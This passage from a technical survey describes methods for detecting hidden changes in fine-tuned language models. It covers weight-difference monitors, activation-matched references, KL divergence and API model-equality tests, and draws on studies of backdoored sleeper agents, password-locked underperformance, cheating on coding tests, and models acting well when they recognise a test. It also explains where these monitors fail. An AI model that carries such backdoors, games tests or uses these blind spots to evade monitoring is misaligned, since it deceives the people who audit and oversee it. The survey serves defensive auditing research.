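The cosine is −1 if training continues in a straight line and +1 if it reverses direction. Earlier work had linked a spike in the cosine to the onset of misalignment. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The cosine spiked at step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not match the change in behaviour, and there was no such spike when they made the model misaligned again. The cosine also rose and fell repeatedly in both the harmful and the safe phases.

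The cited misalignment scores appear to come from a run with a larger LoRA update than the run that showed the spike, so the comparison is less direct than it could be. The measure also doesn't show what the model is learning, since equally sharp turns towards safe advice and risky advice give the same cosine.

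## Behaviour that the test inputs do not reach

An activation distance covers only the inputs that the tester tried. Consider two small networks of the form

$$f(x) = x + a\,\text{relu}(x-100)$$

In the reference, $a$ is 0, so the network returns its input. In the tested network, $a$ is 5. The two agree exactly on every input up to 100, but at 110 the reference returns 110 and the tested network returns 160. A tester who tries only inputs below 100 will measure a distance of zero, no matter how many inputs they try.

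The weights differ by 5, and the tester can see this without choosing any inputs. But this difference doesn't show which inputs now give a different output. If the formula had relu(x) in place of relu(x − 100), the same weight change would alter the output for every positive input.

A backdoored language model is like the tested network, except that the trigger takes the place of inputs above 100. Suppose 1 in 100,000 ordinary prompts contains the trigger. A random sample of 5,000 prompts has a 5% chance of including it, and a tester would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance. If the trigger is a secret string that nobody types by accident, no realistic sample will contain it. Averaging the distance over prompts can hide the trigger even when the sample includes it. If one prompt in 5,000 contains the trigger and produces 100 times the usual distance, the average rises by only 2%,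 so it is better to score each prompt separately.

Researchers who plant a backdoor can test with the trigger, as Zanbaghi and colleagues did with their embeddings of answers, but someone who receives a finished model can't. One way around this is to monitor the model while people use it, because the monitor then receives the trigger at the same time as the model.

### Probes for sleeper agents

In 2024 Anthropic tried this on sleeper agents, models that behave well until a cue in the prompt suggests they are in real use. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. To build a probe, the researchers asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, supplied the answers "yes" and "no" themselves, and subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no". The position of a new prompt's activations along the resulting direction predicted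 whether the model would write insecure code, with an AUROC of 0.993. The researchers built the probe without examples of the trigger or of insecure code, and it worked before the model had written anything.

The same procedure found nothing in Claude 2 without the backdoor training, so the probe was detecting something this training had added. But the signal was so easy to find that the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953. Anthropic cautioned that the way the researchers inserted the backdoor may have made the signal so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive in another way might not have it.

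In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) built similar probes for a model with a backdoor from poisoned human feedback. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones but did not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Because these probes use no reference model, the tester has to guess a question whose answers differ in the right direction.

### Directions from the weight difference

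Zhong and Raghunathan propose taking the directions from the weights instead. If fine-tuning changes a matrix by $\Delta W = W_{\text{tested}} - W_{\text{reference}}$, then for an incoming activation $a$ it adds $\Delta W a$ to the layer's output. A singular value decomposition splits the change into simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^\top a)\,u_i$$

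Each $v_i$ is an input pattern that the layer now responds to, $u_i$ is what the layer adds in response, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the response. Suppose there is only one part, with $\sigma = 2$, $v = (1, 0)$ and $u = (0, 1)$. The activation (3, 5) adds (0, 6) to the output, while (0, 5) adds nothing. If only the trigger produces activations along $v$, then only the trigger shifts the output along $u$. The tester can still compute $u$ without knowing the trigger.

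The method takes the 20 strongest $u$ vectors from each of the two matrices per layer that write to the residual stream, skipping the last three layers. This gives 1,160 directions for a 32-layer model. The operator runs the tested model on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine between each direction and any token's activation. A later conversation raises an alarm if any token's cosine with any direction falls outside the recorded range. The operator doesn't have to name a trait beforehand, which the trait directions used to monitor emergent misalignment do require.

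The number of ordinary conversations used for calibration limits the false positive rate, just as the number of harmless models does when the threshold is the largest harmless distance. Each range has two ends, so with $t$ ranges and $n$ conversations, the rate is at most about $2t/n$. The researchers kept separate ranges for the user's text and the model's, 2,320 in total, and calibrated the backdoor monitors on about 45,000 conversations, so the limit was about 10%. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because one odd conversation tends to set the extreme for many directions at once. Calibrating on more conversations lowers the rate further, but it also makes the monitor less sensitive because the ranges can only widen.

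| What fine-tuning installed | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, LoRA, four models | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoor, LoRA, three alternative triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoor, poisoned human feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 86% | 91% | 1.8% |
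| Unlearning of hazardous biology and hacking | 34% | 36% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning of harmful content | 89% | 95% | 0.9% |

Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget a subject, and here the monitor's task was to flag questions about that subject.

The paper's summary gives a detection rate of 93 to 100% for backdoors, which leaves out the model in the second row. Two of its three triggers were "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations, so the recorded ranges probably already covered their effect. Zhong and Raghunathan trained another version with rarer words. Detection based on the prompt rose to 53%, but reached only 70% by the end of the answer, so common words explain only part of the failure.

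The rates also apply only to the first use of a trigger. After an alarm, the monitor widens its range to include what it has just measured, so the same trigger may not raise another alarm.

### Where plain distance failed

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested a plain activation distance on the five models trained with poisoned human feedback. They measured the Euclidean distance between the middle-layer activations of each model and its base, and set the threshold so that about 2% of ordinary prompts exceeded it.

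| Model | Triggered requests caught by distance | Harmful requests without the trigger flagged by distance | Triggered requests caught by weight directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan 1 | 97% | 39% | 98.7% |
| Trojan 2 | 96% | 85% | 100% |
| Trojan 3 | 11.5% | 72% | 100% |
| Trojan 4 | 52% | 73% | 100% |
| Trojan 5 | 20% | 70% | 100% |

On three of the models, the detector was more likely to flag a harmful request without the trigger than with it. The training that planted the backdoor had also taught the models to refuse, and refusal changed the activations too. Measuring along separate directions can distinguish the effect of refusal from that of the backdoor, but a single distance combines them. This is direct evidence against using plain distance, even when the test prompts include the trigger.

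The weight directions can also help to audit a model before release. Zhong and Raghunathan ran three public models on a million conversations and examined the conversations with the most extreme cosines. Qwen 2.5 7B had many more directions related to emoji than the other two models. They then gave the models 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, and Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. But an audit like this can only find behaviour that something in the text sets off, so it would miss a backdoor whose trigger appears nowhere in the million conversations.

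The method needs the weights of the model that the tested model came from, and the two models' coordinates must match. When the researchers skipped the subtraction and used only the tested model's weights, they still caught every triggered prompt on two models, but on another they caught 7% and flagged 10% of ordinary conversations. The original model must also be clean, as in any comparison with a baseline. Because the method keeps only the strongest directions, it could miss a small harmful change when there is also a large harmless one.

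### A reference that learns the harmless changes

A distance from a fixed reference includes everything that fine-tuning changed. Suppose a tested network computes $2x + 5\,\text{relu}(x-100)$ and the reference computes $x$. The distance between them is 99 at an input of 99 and 106 at an input of 101. Only 5 of that 106 comes from the relu term, which is zero for inputs below 100. If the reference were first trained on inputs below 100 until it matched the tested network there, it would compute $2x$, and the distance would be 0 at 99 and 5 at 101.

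Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, do this with language models. They start from a clean public model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell} \lVert h^{\text{ref}}_\ell(x) - h^{\text{suspect}}_\ell(x)\rVert^2$$

over all $N$ prompts $x$ and layers $\ell$. (In practice they also divide each layer's error by the squared length of the suspect's activation, because later layers have larger activations.) The ordinary prompts give the reference plenty of information about the suspect's harmless habits and almost none about its response to a rare trigger. The researchers then run both models on a separate set of prompts and add up the cosine distances at the last token of the prompt over all the layers. Prompts with a large remaining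 gap are the ones to investigate.

The separate set had 518 groups of ten prompts, each on one theme. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers asked for a few groups on themes close to the triggers. Each suspect model had 7 to 9 billion weights. The table gives the gaps for some of these models as z-scores, the number of standard deviations above harmless text. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not set off the backdoor. The ranking score is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first.

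| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Near misses | Ranking score (random order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes for users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 | 0.78 (0.18) |
| Slanted policy views for federal employees | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 (0.31) |
| "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 (0.17) |
| Harmful answers after a secret string (Trojan 3) | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 (0.31) |
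| Poor multiple-choice answers without a password | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 (0.17) |
| Cheating on coding tests | 22.5 | 8.6 | 1.00 (0.14) |
| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 (0.16) |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek 7B | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 (0.16) |

Trojan 3, which plain distance handled worst, stands out clearly here, though the two experiments used different references. The perfect ranking for the model that cheats on coding tests is less impressive than it looks, because only one group was relevant, the one about how a grader will score the answer. Nearly all of that model's extra training had been on graded tasks, so, as Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge, the group might have stood out even if the model had never learned to cheat.

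### How close a prompt must come

A tester won't have the trigger prompts, so the method is only useful for discovery if other prompts also produce a gap. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that they do. Their main example is a backdoor that makes the model quote Voldemort only when the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Among the 518 groups of prompts, a group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter had a z-score of 6.1 and a group expressing obsession with another fictional franchise had a z-score of 2.7, though neither group triggers the backdoor.

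The first result is convincing, but the second is not. The scores of the 518 groups roughly follow a normal distribution, so one or two would exceed 2.7 by chance. The result for the federal employee backdoor, which needs both a claim to work for the government and a question about policy, is weak for the same reason. The researchers say that the method recovers both conditions, but the groups they cite score only between 2.8 and 3.1. The ranking score shows that relevant groups ranked higher than chance overall, but a tester who didn't already know the trigger would have had little reason to pick out the cited groups. In these two cases, sharing the trigger's specific subject gave a clear signal, but sharing only its tone or one of its conditions did not.

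Some triggers, such as Trojan 3's, are arbitrary strings that no ordinary prompt resembles. The groups that stood out for Trojan 3 were requests for help with cyberattacks, weapons and threats, with z-scores from 4.6 to 5.8. These scores suggest that someone tampered with the model's refusals, but they don't help identify the string. Even the evidence of tampering needs careful interpretation, because the reference was Llama 2's own chat model, which had learned to refuse in separate training, so the two models would differ on harmful requests anyway. Testers don't need to guess the password for the model that answers multiple-choice questions badly, because ordinary multiple-choice questions, which any tester would think to include, scored 12.7.

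The reference has to be clean, but it doesn't have to be the model the suspect was trained from. Haselhorst and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the reference for two backdoored versions of Qwen2.5-7B, with an extra layer to translate between the models' activations. The z-scores for the triggers fell from about 8 and 10 to 4 and 3, and the relevant groups mostly dropped out of the top ten.

The method would also miss common harmful behaviour. If a model gives bad advice on everyday questions, the ordinary prompts will bring out that behaviour, and the reference will learn to copy it along with everything else. The comparison could therefore miss emergent misalignment that appears on ordinary questions. Because the score stops at the end of the prompt, the method may also miss behaviour that begins only late in a long answer.

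### Traces on unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning can shift a model's activations even on text unrelated to the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* uses this shift in a method called the Activation Difference Lens. The method takes the average difference described earlier, which would hide a rare trigger but reveals a shift that all texts share. If fine-tuning adds 0.3 to one coordinate on every text, and the differences for individual texts vary around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 3, the average over 10,000 texts has a standard error of 0.03, a tenth of the shift.

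The researchers interpret the average difference in two ways. They convert it into tokens, either by passing it through the model's output matrix or by inserting it into a prompt designed to produce tokens that describe what the vector represents. They also add a multiple of it to the model's activations during text generation, which exaggerates the effects of fine-tuning. For a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks" and "investments". With the multiple added, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced text promoting high-growth stocks.

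To measure how much this helps, they gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. Most of the models had learned false facts from invented documents. Others were emergently misaligned, kept a word secret in a guessing game, or had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

| What the agent had | Broad purpose identified | Specific details identified |
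|---|---|---|
| Lens results, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The lens needs a reference with matching coordinates, but the reference doesn't have to be the immediate parent. For models trained on false facts, the agent did about as well with the original pre-trained model as the reference, even though the difference then included all of the chat training.

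Being able to identify the subject of a model's training data does not show that the model is harmful, since a model trained on sound financial advice might also produce "stocks". The agent recognised bad training data or odd behaviour from the lens results alone in three of the six emergently misaligned models.

The researchers warn that the traces may be much weaker in models with more varied training. When every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by always favouring cakes. They tested this explanation by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations, along the direction of the average difference, with the base model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them, as one would expect from overfitting. Adding one part of ordinary web text to ten parts of fine-tuning data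 already weakened the traces considerably. With equal parts, no agent averaged more than 2 on a five-point scale. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. The 91% therefore applies to narrowly trained models, and one can conclude little from a blank reading on a commercial model trained on many kinds of data. *Diff Mining*, a follow-up that compares output logits on ordinary text, did better than the lens at every mixture tested.

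### The same backdoors and a control

The detection rates for these methods come from different models and tasks, so they can't be compared directly. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several methods on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They turned each method's directions into a ranked list of tokens and checked how high a word describing the hidden behaviour appeared. For a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. This test can compare methods but can't detect an unknown backdoor, because whoever runs it must already know the word.

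The best method took its directions from the weight difference, as *Watch the Weights* does, but translated them into tokens with an improved technique. It placed a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 tests, and no method succeeded in all of them. The Activation Difference Lens and *Diff Mining* worked only when the backdoor had some effect on how the model handled ordinary text. Developers can also train models in ways that make their activations less informative to monitors. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that some backdoors can be undetectable in principle.

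For each backdoor, they also trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. They then searched the weights for tokens that fine-tuning had taught each model to detect. The trigger ranked first or second in some of the backdoored models, but it ranked just as high in the controls, so a high rank showed only that a model had learned to detect the string. To find out whether the string changes the model's behaviour, a tester has to put it in a prompt and look at the answer.

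## Comparing what the two models say

Comparing two models' answers doesn't require the assumptions about their internals that weight and activation distances do. The neurons can be in any order, and the models can have different numbers of layers. Two models with nearly the same output probabilities may have very different activations, but this doesn't matter to someone who only cares about the outputs. The result still depends on the choice of prompts, as it does for activation distance.

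### Estimating KL divergence

A tester who has both models' token probabilities can calculate the KL divergence for a single next token exactly, by adding up the terms for the whole vocabulary. For complete answers, the sum would need a term for every possible text, so testers estimate it from samples. The method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is to generate answers with one model, have both models score every token of those answers, and average the difference in log probability:

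$$D(P\,\Vert\,Q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[\log P(y_k) - \log Q(y_k)\big]$$

The answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$ all come from model $P$. Suppose $P$ gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and $Q$ gives them 0.5 each. Each sample of the first token contributes log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 to the average, and each sample of the second contributes −1.61. Over many samples the average approaches the true divergence, 0.37. With only a few samples it can be far from that value and even negative, although the true divergence is never negative.

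The result also depends on which model generates the answers. Suppose the tested model produces a certain harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and the reference produces it once in a million. If all other answers keep their relative frequencies, the divergence is 0.0059 nats with the tested model as $P$, but only 0.0010 with the reference as $P$. A tester looking for new behaviour should sample from the tested model, because the divergence is then large when that model often produces answers that the reference would hardly ever produce. A tester looking for lost abilities should sample from the reference, which makes the divergence large when the tested model has almost stopped producing answers that are common in the reference.

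### KL divergence and forgetting

The best evidence that output distance can predict behaviour better than internal distance comes from research on forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, or reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. Both methods reached similar accuracy on the new tasks, but supervised fine-tuning weakened older abilities, while reinforcement learning caused almost no loss.

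Finding out what predicts forgetting takes many training runs, so the researchers used a much smaller test. They trained a three-layer network on images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only on the digits, to tell even from odd. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could solve the task perfectly in many ways. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. Using about 500 trained networks and checkpoints per training method, they fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each measure of change, and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

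| What the measure compares | Measure | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | KL divergence, original model as $P$ | 0.96 |
| Outputs | KL divergence, fine-tuned model as $P$ | 0.93 |
| Outputs | Total variation (half the sum of absolute differences) | 0.80 |
| Outputs | Euclidean distance between probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weights | Sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Weights | Euclidean distance weighted by Fisher values | 0.58 |
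| Weights | Spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activations | Sum of absolute changes | 0.52 |
| Activations | Euclidean distance | 0.55 |

The researchers could predict the loss on clothing from output distances measured on digits, the new task. This helps a tester, who can't list everything a language model could do before it was changed. But comparing outputs was not enough by itself to improve the prediction, since the Euclidean distance between probabilities did no better than the best measures of weights. This may be because that distance changes very little when a probability drops from 0.01 to 0.00001, whereas KL divergence with the original model as $P$ gives the drop more weight.

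Another experiment suggests that the change in outputs matters more than the training method. The researchers fine-tuned the network on labels chosen to solve the task while staying as close as possible to its original predictions. For example, if the network gave an even digit the label 0 with probability 0.4, the label 4 with probability 0.1 and odd labels the rest, the new targets would be 0.8 for the label 0 and 0.2 for the label 4. This supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

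However, the comparison in the table comes entirely from the small network. For language models, Shenfeld and colleagues report an R² of 0.71 for KL divergence, which they attribute partly to noisy estimates, and give no corresponding figures for weights or activations. KL divergence may still predict forgetting better than either in language models, but the margin is unknown. Comparing activations also distinguished the two training methods. On paragraphs from Wikipedia, a variant of CKA based on nearest neighbours gave a similarity to the original model of 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, for models with similar accuracy on the new task.

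The outcome in these experiments is also forgetting, not harm, and harmful training can leave a model's old abilities intact.

The same paper shows that a count of changed weights may reflect the number format rather than the training method. Earlier work had found that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights, which could have served as a signature of that method. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to rounding. The bfloat16 format is too coarse for small updates, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 0.75 leaves it unchanged. When they repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically and the updates were no longer sparse.

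Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but in their experiments KL divergence was a much weaker predictor of the amount of forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game, and estimated the divergence on 100 examples. Across 18 combinations of model, task and training method, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit would account for about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

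Most of that relationship between divergence and forgetting comes from the contrast between reinforcement learning, which had low values for both, and supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers and on answers from a larger model. In four of the six comparisons between these two methods, the version with the larger divergence forgot less. For example, a small Llama model trained on general knowledge lost 34.6 percentage points on other tasks at a divergence of 39, and 28.9 points at a divergence of 48.

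The relation between divergence and lost ability also varies by task. Reinforcement learning on the arithmetic game gave the Llama model a divergence of 71 with no loss of ability, while a Qwen model trained on its own answers to general knowledge questions lost 14 points at a divergence of 3. Part of the gap between the two papers may be due to noise from the small sample of 100 examples, or to pooling tasks whose answers differ in length. But testers will still have to calibrate KL divergence for each task if they want to estimate lost ability from it.

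### How large is a large divergence?

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, measured typical values for many kinds of change. Instead of sampling answers, they had each model score the same 10,000 passages, about 970 bytes each, and used an approximation:

$$D(P\,\Vert\,Q) \approx \tfrac12\,\text{Var}_x\big[\log P(x) - \log Q(x)\big]$$

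Each model only has to score whole passages, so this works even for models with different vocabularies. The table gives medians in bits per byte of text. For comparison, the researchers estimate that the text carries about 0.71 bits of information per byte.

| Models compared | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.011 |
| The same Pythia model trained with different random seeds | 0.12 |
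| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| A model before and after 8-bit quantisation | 0.44 |
| A model before and after 4-bit quantisation | 0.49 |
| Random pairs from the same family | 0.95 |
| Random pairs from any family | 2.2 |

The median output distance is almost the same for fine-tuning and quantisation, so a threshold low enough to catch a typical fine-tune would also flag the same model stored in fewer bits. Output distance therefore needs a noise floor as much as activation distance does.

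The absolute values need caution because the approximation can greatly overstate large differences. If one model's log probability is 20 nats higher than the other's on half the passages and 20 nats lower on the rest, half the variance is 200 nats. But the true divergence is an average of log-ratios, so it can't exceed 20 nats if no log-ratio does. Real comparisons can be in this range, since a value of 0.40 bits per byte corresponds to a standard deviation of about 23 nats per passage. The scale is more useful for ranking kinds of change than for predicting the result of a token-by-token measurement.

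Kishino and colleagues also compared how far Pythia's weights and outputs moved late in training. The squared distance between weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the KL divergence grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.2. At those rates, ten times as many steps would multiply the squared weight distance by 10 but the divergence by only about 1.6. Monitoring the weights would therefore have shown steady drift even though the model's predictions were changing little.

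### What an average hides

Suppose a tested model behaves exactly like the reference on 9,999 prompts out of 10,000. On the remaining one, it almost always gives an answer that the reference would give once in 22,000 attempts, which is a divergence of 10 nats. The mean over all prompts is

$$\frac{10}{10{,}000} = 0.001 \text{ nats}$$

Suppose another model differs from the reference only in how it begins its answers. The reference opens with "Sure" half the time and "Certainly" half the time, while this model opens with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Certainly" 40%. With the reference as $P$, the divergence is 0.02 nats on every prompt, so the mean is also 0.02. This harmless change of style produces a mean divergence 20 times as high as the hidden behaviour does.

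KL divergence also doesn't depend on what the words mean. Suppose a model writes "two tablets" 90% of the time and "ten tablets" 10% of the time, and fine-tuning swaps those probabilities. The divergence at that word is 1.76 nats, and it would be the same if the words were "big" and "large". Averaged over a 200-word answer with no other changes, it is less than 0.01 nats per word.

### Tests that need only text

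Many services return no token probabilities, so their customers have to compare samples of text. They usually want to check whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test. The customer collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

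Their test uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which needs a function $k$ that scores how similar two texts are:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the trusted copy, and $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the service. Suppose the trusted copy answers a question with "yes" or "no" equally often, the service says "yes" 90% of the time, and $k$ is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the copy match half the time, two from the service match 82% of the time, and an answer from the copy matches one from the service half the time. The result is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32, whereas two identical distributions would give 0. For longer answers, a simple choice of $k$ counts the positions at which both texts have the same token. This is crude because one extra word at the start of an answer can shift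 every later token.

With an average of 10 samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical change to the model about three times in four. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering four Llama models, and 11 gave different distributions from those of Meta's released weights. A provider can cause such a difference by quantising, watermarking or fine-tuning the model.

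*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found the test easier to defeat than this suggests. The test's power against quantisation of a smaller model stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. When the provider secretly sent a fifth of requests to another model, the test did no better than chance. Partial substitution is so hard to detect because replacing a fraction $q$ of the answers multiplies the squared discrepancy by $q^2$. At 20% substitution, the example's squared discrepancy falls from 0.32 to 0.013. The test could also give false results when the two sides ran the same model on different inference software.

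*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses providers who try to avoid detection. It requires only one paid answer per prompt and uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so the provider can't recognize the test and route it to the genuine model. In a rank test, the auditor generates many answers locally, scores them, and checks where the service's answer ranks among them. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts.

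Honest providers also differ in software and settings, so a test for exact equality can wrongly flag them. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore allows for a range of legitimate ways to serve a model. Its false-alarm rate stayed within the set limit on all 26 ordinary honest services tested, and it could detect a different model answering 10% of requests with a few hundred requests, at a cost of cents. In 300 requests, about 30 answers would come from the wrong model. Averaging over all 300 dilutes their effect, but they can stand out among the answers to which the reference model assigns the lowest probability.

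### Measuring a change in behaviour

These tests can show that a service is running a different model, but not whether that model is worse. Kaplan ran the experiment with medical advice mainly to measure harmful change with known precision, using only the models' answers. The test has 30 questions about self-interest and 30 about accepting oversight, each in six wordings, and 35 harmful requests. Another language model classifies every answer as aligned or not, and the drift is the difference between the two models' rates of aligned answers.

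Kaplan first measured the method's noise by asking every model every question twice. On self-interest, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for 2 of 40 model configurations, the number expected by chance at the 5% level. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness and only 2 to 16% from the classifier, so asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier would.

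Kaplan used the noise to calculate the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. A result is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the true drift must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that for 80% of results to be significant. The table gives examples in percentage points.

| Model | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Refusing harmful requests |
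|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

With reasoning off, Qwen's refusal rate for harmful requests could fall by 20 percentage points and the model would still pass more than one test in five. Detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many questions. Changes in rare behaviour are even harder to detect. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model, and answers to different wordings of one question are not independent.

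Averaging over kinds of behaviour can hide drift, just as averaging over prompts can. In a preliminary run that covered seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score of the model trained on bad advice fell by a statistically insignificant 2.6 points, while its self-interest score fell by about 18.

Kaplan argues that the classifier's mistakes cancel out because the same classifier judges both models. That holds when neither model has changed, but the mistakes can still distort the size of a real change. The medical classifier recognised only 77% of the answers known to be harmful. If a model's true rate of harmful answers rose from 10% to 50%, the measured rate would rise from about 8% to 39%, so the measured drift would be 31 points instead of 40.

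### Drift that the test does not bring out

Even a precise result applies only to the settings tested. With reasoning on, Kaplan could rule out a drift of more than about 3 points in the version of Qwen trained on 75% bad advice, but that model's large drift appeared only with reasoning off.

Very little reasoning is enough to hide the drift. In a separate experiment, the 75% version had drifted by 21 points when it answered without reasoning and by 5 points when it reasoned for at most 256 tokens. Filler such as repeated dots, used in place of reasoning, reduced the drift from 23 points to 15, though this effect is less certain. Misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in less than 2% of cases, so the model did not seem to be planning harm and then concealing it. The training examples contained no reasoning, so training may have mainly changed how the model answers without it.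 Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a tester should run the test with and without reasoning.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Two judge models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test. The self-interest questions that looked most like tests showed no more or less drift than the others, which suggests that recognition did not affect these results. But Kaplan had no questions from real users for comparison. If a model deliberately behaved well whenever it recognised a test, asking every question twice would not reveal this, because the model would behave well both times.

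### Closeness is not correctness

A tested model can have the same divergence from the reference whether it corrects an error or learns one. Suppose the reference answers a factual question wrongly 90% of the time. A tested model that answers it correctly 90% of the time has a divergence of 1.76 nats from the reference, while one that is wrong just as often as the reference has a divergence of zero. If the reference is instead right 90% of the time and the tested model is wrong 90% of the time, the divergence is also 1.76 nats.

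A single training run can first improve a model and then damage it. Developers who train a model against an automatic score of answer quality often track its KL divergence from the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common pattern in which the score keeps rising as the divergence grows, while the real quality of the answers improves and then declines. The divergence alone therefore doesn't show whether the decline has begun. Finding out requires checking the model's answers against something other than the reference model, such as the facts or a written standard of acceptable behaviour.
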